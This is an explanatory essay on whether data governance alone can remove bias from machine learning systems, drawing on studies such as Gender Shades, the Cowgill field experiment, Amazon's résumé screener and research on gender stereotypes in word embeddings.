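# Whether data governance alone can remove bias from machine learning systems

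## What bias, data governance and neutral data mean

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from recorded examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use such programs to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, extra care or bail. Some of these programs have treated certain groups worse than others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their prospects and systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. This is usually called bias, meaning a systematic difference, considered unfair, in how a system treats or affects groups of people.

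Because a machine learning system learns its rules from examples, one obvious remedy for bias is to manage those examples carefully. An organisation can control how it collects, checks, balances and documents its data, and this is the core of what laws and company policies call data governance. Whether data governance alone can remove bias depends partly on facts about machine learning and partly on what "bias" and "data governance" mean.

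### From past applications to a decision

A company that receives thousands of job applications might want software to pick out the promising ones. It starts with the records of about 1,000 people who applied in earlier years. Each record contains *features*, which are pieces of information about the applicant, such as years of experience, qualifications, previous job titles and the words of the covering letter. The company also needs a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. It would like to predict who would do the job well, but it never found that out for the people it turned away, so it uses the rating that a recruiter gave each applicant at the time. The rating is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. The records may also include *protected attributes*, characteristics such as sex, race or religion on the basis of which discrimination law forbids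 unfair treatment.

A model is a function with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs each past applicant's features through the function, compares the result with the recruiter's rating and changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this many times. The quantity it reduces, such as the average squared gap, is the *objective*, and somebody at the company has to choose it. The team also holds some records back from training. In a worked example about loans, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) divides 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test on people outside the training data.

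When a new application arrives, the model turns its features *x* into a *score*, ŷ = *f*(*x*). In Baumann's notation, the simplest decision rule compares this score with a fixed *threshold* τ: the decision *D* is 1 if ŷ > τ and 0 otherwise. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the company sets τ at 0.7, an applicant who scores 0.72 goes on the shortlist and one who scores 0.69 does not. The company chooses the threshold separately from training, and may pick 0.7 because it has time for forty interviews. A recruiter then reads the shortlist, perhaps with the scores beside the names, and decides whom to invite before anyone knows how well any of the applicants would do.

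### Two senses of bias

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias neutrally as deviation from a standard, so each standard has its own kind of bias. Statistical bias is deviation from a true value, moral bias from a moral norm, and legal bias from the law.

In statistics, "bias" means systematic error and implies no blame. Random errors, by contrast, cancel out on average. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on whether algorithms can be biased, gives the example of a sample whose average height is 210 cm, drawn from a population whose average is 170 cm. The difference of 40 cm is the *estimator bias*. If the organisers had pinned the sign-up sheet near the top of a noticeboard, the cause would be *selection bias*, meaning that members of the population did not all have the same chance of entering the sample. *Bias is a Math Problem,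 AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) says the word's bad reputation within statistics may have begun with Ronald Fisher, who used it for the drift of an estimate away from the true value. Later phrases such as "researcher bias" turned it into something to eliminate.

For the moral sense, Stinson draws on a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum, who call it "bias of moral import". A system is biased in this sense if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds, whatever its designers intended. Stinson uses alphabetical order to show that the procedure alone does not determine whether a system is biased. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children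 to online classes in alphabetical order, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils with surnames beginning with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson also supervised a university exam in which the last alphabetical group included about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z, all but one of them Asian. Their hall had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others, so the sorting did not disadvantage them.

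Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Suppose the company's recruiters habitually rated women lower than equally able men. A model that predicts those ratings with no average error for either sex is a statistically unbiased predictor of them, but it is unfair to women. A model that overestimates every applicant by exactly 0.1 is statistically biased but puts no group at a disadvantage. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) makes the same distinction for data collection, which can be statistically sound and still lead to morally or legally biased decisions when the society it samples is unequal.

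Much technical work defines bias as a gap between an algorithm's result and the truth. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that such definitions leave out both the harm and the social conditions behind it. US courts distinguish *disparate treatment*, a less favourable decision about a person because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group. Using "bias" alone for unfairness and "statistical bias" for the gap between result and truth avoids confusion.

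### Where bias can originate

Unfairness can come from society, from the people who build the system, or from the people who use it. Society may be unequal, and the data may record that inequality accurately. The builders choose whom to sample, what to measure, which objective to train for, and where to set the threshold. Users interpret the outputs and act on them, sometimes in ways the builders never planned.

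Suresh and Guttag sort the same problems into seven sources of harm, ordered by the stages of a system's life. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 1270, uses three broader categories. *Systemic* bias results from the practices of institutions and can occur without conscious prejudice. *Statistical and computational* bias stems from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing and modelling. *Human* bias consists of the systematic errors of thought that people bring to building a system or reading its output.

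| Source of harm (Suresh and Guttag) | How it arises | Example in screening applicants | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data reflect an unequal world | Employers long shut women out of engineering, so fewer have senior experience | Systemic |
| Representation | The sample has too few people of some kind | Hardly any past applicants trained abroad | Statistical and computational |
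| Measurement | A proxy is too crude, or fits some groups worse than others | A recruiter's rating stands in for ability | Statistical and computational |
| Aggregation | One model covers groups for whom a feature means different things | A career break is parental leave for some, dismissal for others | Statistical and computational |
| Learning | Modelling choices widen differences in performance | Training for overall accuracy favours the commonest career paths | Statistical and computational |
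| Evaluation | The test data or the measure of success misses part of the population | The company tests the model on head-office applicants only | Statistical and computational |
| Deployment | People use the output for something other than its purpose | Managers set starting pay by the screening score | Human |

The NIST chart of biases lists five of these seven by name. The definitions of the other two, aggregation bias and learning bias, put them in its middle category. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Stinson mentions Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys so that a city could direct its road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so more reports came from there. One could blame this on an unequal society, a design that depended on certain phones, or a mismatch between the expected and the actual users, and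 it is hard to say which is right.

Distinguishing between kinds of bias matters because similar disparities can need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her colleague has a résumé-screening model, trained on human ratings, that marks down women. He also collects many more records of women, but his model does not improve.

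Their formal version shows why. Let *X* and *Y* be what one would like to know about people, here their real skills and suitability. A sampling function *s* determines which people enter the dataset. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into the recorded values *X′* and *Y′*. Training produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*. A function *k* computes how good *f* is, and a function *h* describes how an institution gets from a prediction to a decision. The medical researcher had a problem in *s*, and more records of women fixed it. Her colleague's problem was in *t*, which turns suitability into a rating, and every new record he collected had gone through the same *t*.

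### Data governance, narrow and broad

In business use, data governance covers far more than fairness. Abraham, Schneider and vom Brocke (2019), in *Data governance*, describe it as the exercise of authority and control over the management of data, to raise the data's value and keep down cost and risk. Only some of this concerns bias, and that part can be defined narrowly or broadly.

In the *narrow* sense, data governance means rules and practices for the content of datasets, covering how to collect them, check that they represent the population, find errors, balance or filter them, and document them. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, it acts on *s* and on the recorded values in *X′* and *Y′*. In the *broad* sense, it also covers the design choices and assumptions behind the data, including the choice of *r* and *t*. Article 10(2) of the EU AI Act follows the broad sense. Its list of practices,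 as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, includes "the relevant design choices" and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". *Data Governance*, an online engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act lists these practices without defining the term.

Under narrow governance, the company's auditors would check that the recruiters' ratings had been copied correctly, that none were missing and that the data included enough women. The data could pass all these checks even if the ratings themselves were slanted. Under broad governance, the auditors would also have to ask whether the ratings measure suitability at all, and they might tell the company to predict something else, such as performance after a year in the job. Two people may therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether data governance would have caught the problem, because they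 define it differently.

Even in the broad sense, data governance has limits. A paper by Black, Naidu and others, reprinted for students in Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, lists seven stages at which builders make consequential choices: assessing whether a system is viable, formulating the problem, collecting data, preprocessing it, statistical modelling, testing and validation, and deployment. Narrow governance covers collection, preprocessing and the content of the test data. Broad governance also covers part of problem formulation. Neither covers the objective, the threshold or how the recruiter reads the shortlist.

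Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the term "data governance" further, to information that systems infer, generate and act upon, because a system's actions produce new data that feed back into it. They hold that governing the data at only one point in time cannot govern this loop. That may well be sensible advice for an organisation. But if data governance includes everything that happens to data and everything anyone does with the results, the claim that it can remove bias on its own is close to true by definition, and no longer helps a company or a legislator decide where to act.

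### Neutral data

People mean at least three things when they call data neutral. Some mean that the dataset contains no protected attributes, for example because a company deleted the columns for sex, race and religion before training. Others mean that it contains nothing offensive, such as slurs in covering letters or insults in recruiters' notes. Statisticians are more likely to mean a fair sample, in which each part of the population appears in proportion to its real size.

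A dataset can meet one criterion for neutrality and fail another. Records without a column for sex may come almost entirely from men, and a well-proportioned sample may be full of insults. All three criteria describe the dataset, whereas bias concerns what happens to people. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that bias can emerge from patterns of information processing that look innocuous. If so, the absence of objectionable records would be weak evidence that a system is unbiased. People who trust clean data expect neutral data to lead to unbiased treatment.

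### The claim in four premises

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the developers had trained the tool mainly on pictures of white people, and that with a dataset from Senegal everyone would have looked African. Stinson reports that LeCun and other prominent researchers have made this point several times. Concluding from it that data governance alone can remove bias requires four premises.

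1. Unfairness comes from defects in the data, such as errors, gaps or a skewed sample.
2. Inspection of the data reveals these defects.
3. Changing the data removes them without creating others.
4. Later stages add no unfairness of their own.

For the company, this means that if women score too low, something is wrong with or missing from the 1,000 records, and a careful auditor can find it. It also means that the company can then correct, add, reweight or delete records without causing problems elsewhere, and that the objective, the threshold and the recruiters will not bias the result.

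Read strictly, premise 1 implies premise 4, because if all unfairness comes from defective data, none comes from anything later. The two are still worth separating because different evidence bears on each. Unfair decisions that result from accurate and representative data would count against premise 1. Two systems built on the same data would count against premise 4 if one treated a group worse than the other did.

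The dispute is over whether data governance alone can remove bias. Stinson rejects LeCun's position but still regards fixing biased datasets as absolutely necessary, and Schwartz and colleagues call work on how representative datasets are vital.

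## The case that bias is a data problem

After his remark about the sharpening tool, LeCun argued that data are the main source of bias in modern systems and that fixing the training data is the most efficient remedy. Many people had taken the remark to mean that data are the only source, a claim he did not believe and one that is easier to dismiss. A field experiment, two audits and a mathematical analysis of prediction errors support parts of the view he defended.

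### The exchange of June 2020

The tool, PULSE, takes a blurred photograph and searches for a realistic sharp face that would match it when shrunk to the same size. Many faces fit one blurred picture, so the result depends heavily on which faces the system has learned to produce. PULSE also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and turned Muhammad Ali into a white man, the news site VentureBeat reported. Like LeCun, its developers blamed racially imbalanced training data. When they trained it on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to the newsletter article *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

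Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied to LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the posts that followed. LeCun answered that if he had meant that, he would have written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of what he called societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective, and how people deploy the system.

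He still considered data the primary source of bias. Seven years earlier, most machine learning systems had used features that engineers designed by hand, and each design could introduce bias. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, learns its own features from raw inputs such as pixels. He argued that choosing one kind of network over another does not in itself make a system favour certain people. He proposed showing the network each category of example equally often during training, which forces it to use the features that matter for all of them.

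Other researchers disputed several steps of this argument. Yoav Goldberg wrote that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible and that systems can amplify a small bias in their data. Maxim Raginsky pointed out that researchers usually explain learning as an interaction of data, architecture, training algorithm and objective, and saw no reason to explain bias differently. El Mahdi El Mhamdi predicted that even a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised the average squared error, whereas an objective based on the median might produce more black faces. Alex Rubinsteyn remarked that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell worried that blaming the data relieves designers of responsibility for their own assumptions.

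Gebru's objection was broader than these. In a talk that Last Week in AI quoted, she said that fairness is "not just about data sets" or mathematics but also about society. LeCun soon announced that he was leaving Twitter. Sara Hooker, another machine learning researcher, later developed the reply that model design also contributes to bias.

Little of this exchange was based on measurement. Data are the *primary* source of bias only if they contribute more than any other cause, and an experiment can at least compare some of the causes.

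### Biased programmers or biased data

A popular alternative to the data explanation is that bias comes from the people who write the code, most of whom are men and few of whom are black or Latino. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared the two explanations in a field experiment. They asked each of about 400 machine learning engineers to build an algorithm that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with more experience. Each algorithm then predicted scores for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

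The data came from an international OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real test result. They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

1. The control group received a skewed sample of the survey.
2. Another group received a sample without this skew.
3. A third group received the skewed sample and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
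4. The last group received the skewed sample, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

Within each group the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. Under the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the trial, some students had to reach a higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit. The test data also contained pairs of people who were identical except for gender, so any difference between their predicted scores had to come from gender.

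Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. Engineers with the better data sample made less biased predictions, and about two-thirds of that improvement came directly from the data. The rest came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with good data worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards, apparently because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. Rules that improve data may therefore also change how people work with the data.

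The evidence that bias comes from programmers was weaker. Female engineers, engineers from minorities and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote code that was no less biased than anyone else's. Diversity did help when predictions were combined. Two men's prediction errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled more of the error than averaging two men's.

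Telling engineers about the problem had modest effects. The reminder made their algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, the random scatter in predictions, rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than engineers who received only the reminder.

Because the researchers assigned the data at random, this is strong evidence that the skewed sample caused the bias. But "most" refers only to the causes the experiment compared. The researchers had already chosen a good outcome to predict, since a mathematics test measures mathematical skill fairly directly, and no employer set a threshold or acted on the scores. The results therefore show that data contributed more to bias than the engineers' demographics and attitudes did, but not how data compares with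 the choice of label or the use of the output. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

The "biased data" were also biased in only one way. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua describe a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, with a selection bias against women. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the fault was in the sampling function *s*, and the recorded scores were all real. The experiment did not test representative data from an unequal society. If poorer schooling had lowered some group's scores, the representative sample would have reflected those scores accurately, and an algorithm that predicted them correctly would have counted as unbiased.

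### Face analysis before and after an audit

Commercial face analysis is the best-known case of a large disparity that shrank quickly. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two common test sets were poorly suited to this because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin, and only 4.4% of those in the first were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin on a standard six-point scale, and 21.3% of the people in the set were darker-skinned women.

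On this set, error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A customer who saw only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, might have thought the products worked for everybody. Poor photographs did not explain the gap in error rates. The pictures of South Africa's parliament were consistent and high-quality for both lighter- and darker-skinned members, yet every one of Microsoft's errors on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

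The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three released new versions. In August 2018 researchers ran the same test again.

| Product | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Gap between best and worst subgroup, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

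Overall error fell too, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not have to sacrifice accuracy for other customers. Two products that the first audit had not covered did much worse in 2018. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident.

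The companies credited better data. IBM stated that AI systems "are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos made similar statements. Earlier work that Buolamwini and Gebru mention offers circumstantial support, since face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tended to do better on their own populations. But the companies did not disclose their training data, and they changed more than the data. According to the trade site Biometric Update, Microsoft expanded its training and test datasets and improved the classifier. The follow-up audit shows that companies could close most of a gap within months, but unlike the experiment with engineers, it cannot separate the effect of new pictures from that of a new model. The products may also have fitted this particular test set, which the auditors had not released, although their paper contained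 enough information to rebuild it.

To address the weaknesses that the audit had exposed, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces, but it took them from Flickr photographs without giving the photographs' owners a chance to consent to their use in face recognition.

The improvement did not extend to all face software. NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests how well software matches two photographs of the same person, which is a different task from labelling a face male or female. For a study published in December 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases. Depending on the algorithm, false matches between different people were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

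NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table last updated in March 2025, tracks how false matches and missed matches vary with age, sex and race. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that by autumn 2026 the best-performing algorithms had changed but the disparities remained. It has also become harder to define when the gap has closed. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported that the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single metric reliably assesses demographic bias in face recognition.

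A defender of the data view can reply that the disparities persist because the training sets are still skewed. That may be true of some products, but outsiders cannot check while vendors keep their training data secret. A skewed sample is also only one possible reason a system is less accurate for one group.

### Where a gap in accuracy comes from

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) treat a gap in error between two groups as unfair. They ask what causes the gap and work out when more data will close it.

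Suppose a company trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of the same size. For an applicant with given features, the predictions would differ somewhat from one model to the next. The expected error then has three parts:

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make. Two applicants with identical records may still turn out differently.
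- *Statistical bias* is the distance between that best prediction and the average prediction of all the models. It is large when the model is too simple, as when a straight line has to fit a curve.
- *Variance* is the scatter of the individual models around their own average. It tends to be large when a flexible model has few examples to learn from.

Let *Y* be the true outcome, *y\** the best prediction, *ỹ* the average prediction and *ŷ* the prediction of one model. If the measure of error is the squared difference, or squared loss, the parts simply add up:

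E[(*Y* − *ŷ*)²] = E[(*Y* − *y\**)²] + (*y\** − *ỹ*)² + E[(*ỹ* − *ŷ*)²]

Here E means the average over outcomes and training samples. Averaging each term over the members of a group gives the group's noise, statistical bias and variance, and the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three terms. With yes-or-no predictions, the sum needs weights, and variance can reduce error because when most models get a case wrong, a model whose prediction differs from the majority's gets it right.

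An invented example shows what extra data can do. Group A is well represented in the training data and group B is not.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Group B after more data on B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Record further features |
| Statistical bias | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Collect more examples |
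| Total | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.15 | |

The original gap is 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10. Adding records of group B cuts that group's variance from 0.09 to 0.02, which reduces the gap to 0.03. More records of the same kind will do little to reduce the remaining gap, because it comes from a model that suits group A better than group B. The company would need a different model, and data governance, even in the broad sense, does not cover the choice of model.

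When Chen and colleagues predicted readers' ratings of books from the text of reviews, the average squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Their estimates suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the difference.

Chen and colleagues had mixed results for income. They used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners classed as low earners) by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, this difference would settle at about 0.04, while the difference in false positive rates (the share of low earners classed as high earners) would stay at about 0.08. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women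 but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help. Like the remedy for the book reviews, this would change the data, but by recording more detail about each person instead of adding more examples.

An auditor who checks only each group's share of the records can also misjudge which groups get the least accurate predictions. A third test involved predicting deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, rather than for White patients, who made up 70.8%.

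The decomposition is difficult to use in practice. A company can estimate variance by retraining its model on different subsets of the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and statistical bias often cannot be estimated directly, because they depend on the best possible prediction, which is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues offer a partial solution. Noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when a company compares two models trained on the same features, and the comparison can reveal a difference in statistical bias.

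Chen and colleagues also treat the recorded outcome as the truth and explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. If a model perfectly reproduced recruiters' slanted ratings, all three terms in their analysis would be zero for both sexes.

### Repair before or after training

Within those limits, the decomposition gives a reason to prefer improving the data to correcting the model later. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model without additional information can equalise errors across them only by adding statistical bias or variance. Some correction methods do this deliberately by replacing some of a trained model's predictions with random ones. Chen and colleagues consider that ethically unjustifiable when a hospital is scoring how ill its patients are. Recording another useful feature could narrow the gap in errors between groups and make the predictions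 more accurate.

In *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing*, Urchs (2025) similarly argues that "downstream" repair, made after training, is the wrong way to reduce gender discrimination in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She says developers should work "upstream", on the text from which a model learns. Urchs studied how ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3, answered English and German prompts written from a female, male or neutral perspective. Neutral prompts produced too many female characters, and answers to gendered prompts overemphasized diversity. She attributes these new distortions to attempts to reduce gender discrimination after training.

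Her own upstream method finds the people mentioned in a text, records the terms and descriptions used for them, and compares these by gender, including how favourable the descriptions are. She applied it to 1.8 million German newspaper articles spanning four decades and used an extended version to build a gender-balanced collection from them. An advantage over adjusting a finished chatbot is that a reader can inspect what changed.

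One chatbot's overcorrection is weak evidence against late repair in general. Urchs's conclusion also depends on early repair being safer, but attempts to balance datasets have sometimes created new distortions.

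## Representative data from an unequal society

The experiment with engineers and the audits of face analysis both involved datasets that left people out. Historical bias can arise even when a dataset is complete and accurate, because the society it records is unequal. This counts against the premise that unfairness comes from defects in the data. It also weakens the premise that inspection reveals the problem, because an auditor who compares such a dataset with the world will find that they match.

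### Accurate records, unfair results

Suppose a company wants software that suggests starting salaries for accountants, and it obtains complete and correct pay records for every accountant in the country. Men with five years' experience earn an average of 50,000 a year, while women with the same experience who do the same work equally well earn an average of 45,000. If training minimises the average squared error, the model's best prediction for people it cannot tell apart is their average pay. A model that receives sex as a feature will therefore suggest 50,000 for a man with five years' experience and 45,000 for a woman with the same experience.

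This model's estimates of what accountants earn have no statistical bias. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, neither the sampling function *s* nor the measurement functions *r* and *t* distort the data. Yet if the company turns the estimates into offers, it will pay women 5,000 less than men for the same work. More records of women would only make the estimate of 45,000 more precise.

A defender of the data explanation could call the pay gap a defect in the data. That saves the first premise by broadening "defect" to include accurate records of injustice, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. An auditor could easily calculate the gap, but to tell whether it was unfair, the auditor would also have to know how well each accountant works and decide what pay equal work deserves.

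Historical bias can do harm even when nobody makes a decision about an individual. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that figure, given that accurate results might reinforce a stereotype. They would let the people with a stake in the results decide, including those the stereotype affects, even if their decision went against perfectly accurate data. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

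### Amazon's résumé screener

The usual example of historical bias is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report (Dastin, 2018), is based on five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, a team built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. It created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

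By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

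An auditor who checked whether the résumés represented Amazon's past applicants might well have approved them, since most of those applicants were men. Amazon edited the programs to treat the particular terms neutrally. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

The case is less clear-cut than its fame suggests. Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the mostly male applicant pool and how much from Amazon's earlier choices among those applicants. The sources also said that problems with the data led the tool to recommend unqualified people, and that its results were almost random by the end. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked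 at its recommendations.

### Word associations and the census

Unlike the Amazon case, studies of language offer a measure of the world to compare with what a model has learned. A *word embedding* gives each word a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training places words close together if people use them in similar contexts.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a 2017 paper in *Science*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan examined an embedding built from ordinary web text. They reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair ideas. They concluded that text contains "accurate imprints of our historic biases". Their 2016 draft was titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*.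 The published title drops "necessarily", a claim that experiments on existing text could hardly establish. The 2017 paper also used official figures on women's share of American occupations, which *The Birth of Bias* (2022) later compared with gender associations in a language model.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues made such a comparison across most of the twentieth century in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017 preprint, published 2018). For each occupation, they measured the distance from its vector to the average vector of words for men and subtracted the distance to the average vector of words for women, so a positive result means the occupation lies closer to the words for women. In an embedding trained on Google News, women's share of an occupation in 2015 accounted for 46% of the variation in this measure. Occupations with about equal numbers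 of men and women were about equally close to both sets of words.

Embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990 showed much the same relationship. In each decade, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female. As women entered more occupations after the 1950s, the average score moved towards zero. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender associations of 62 occupations and official British employment figures.

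The embeddings matched stereotypes about occupations more closely than they matched who actually did each job. Garg and colleagues had crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. These ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding, while women's actual share of the same occupations accounted for 41%. When the researchers used both to predict the embedding, only the ratings remained statistically significant. The text had recorded a real division of labour but exaggerated it, and seemingly innocuous text such as a school textbook can do the same.

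### Pictures that contradict the census

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan looked for exaggeration in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They studied age because it has a correct value to measure against, and because the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. For one part of the study, they took 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a dictionary database and collected the top 100 Google images for each. Three people judged the age and gender of every face.

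Human judges might simply see women as younger. The researchers therefore also used photographs of celebrities whose dates of birth are public.

| Images | How the researchers determined age | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 3,434 categories with usable faces | Three human judges, seven age bands | Women younger by 0.37 of a band |
| Film database IMDb | Date of birth and date of photograph | Women 6.5 years younger |
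| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Date of birth and date of photograph | Women 3.3 years younger |
| Celebrities on Google | Date of birth and date of photograph | Women 5.4 years younger |

The census does not publish age by sex for each occupation, so the researchers grouped 867 occupations into five industries and compared those. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed men as older in all three. This comparison is coarse, but pictures that reverse the age gap are hard to explain as an accurate record.

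The researchers found the same association in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, categories that lay closer to men also lay closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models had similar patterns. In June 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same occupation, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

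ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. Scores rose with age, by about 0.04 points more per year for men than for women. This effect is small, and young women scored higher than young men.

Online pictures also affected what people believed. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations while a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. Participants who picked a picture of a woman then estimated the average age in that occupation as 5.5 years lower than those who picked a man. Compared with the control group, participants who picked a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who picked a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. The researchers assigned the type of search at random, but participants chose their own pictures.

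The celebrity photographs show that a dataset can be accurate about one population and misleading about another. Actresses in popular films may be younger than actors because the industry prefers young women. Guilbeault and colleagues think hiring and status in entertainment probably explain the gap among celebrities, though not the association in so much text from other sources. The photographs would then be an accurate record of an unequal film industry, but distorted data for teaching a system what working people look like.

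### Why the remedies differ

When a dataset misrepresents the population, the developer knows what to aim for. If saleswomen are older than salesmen in census data, for example, the developer can add, remove or reweight pictures until the ages in the dataset match the census, which makes the dataset both more accurate and less unfair. Data governance in the narrow sense does this kind of repair well.

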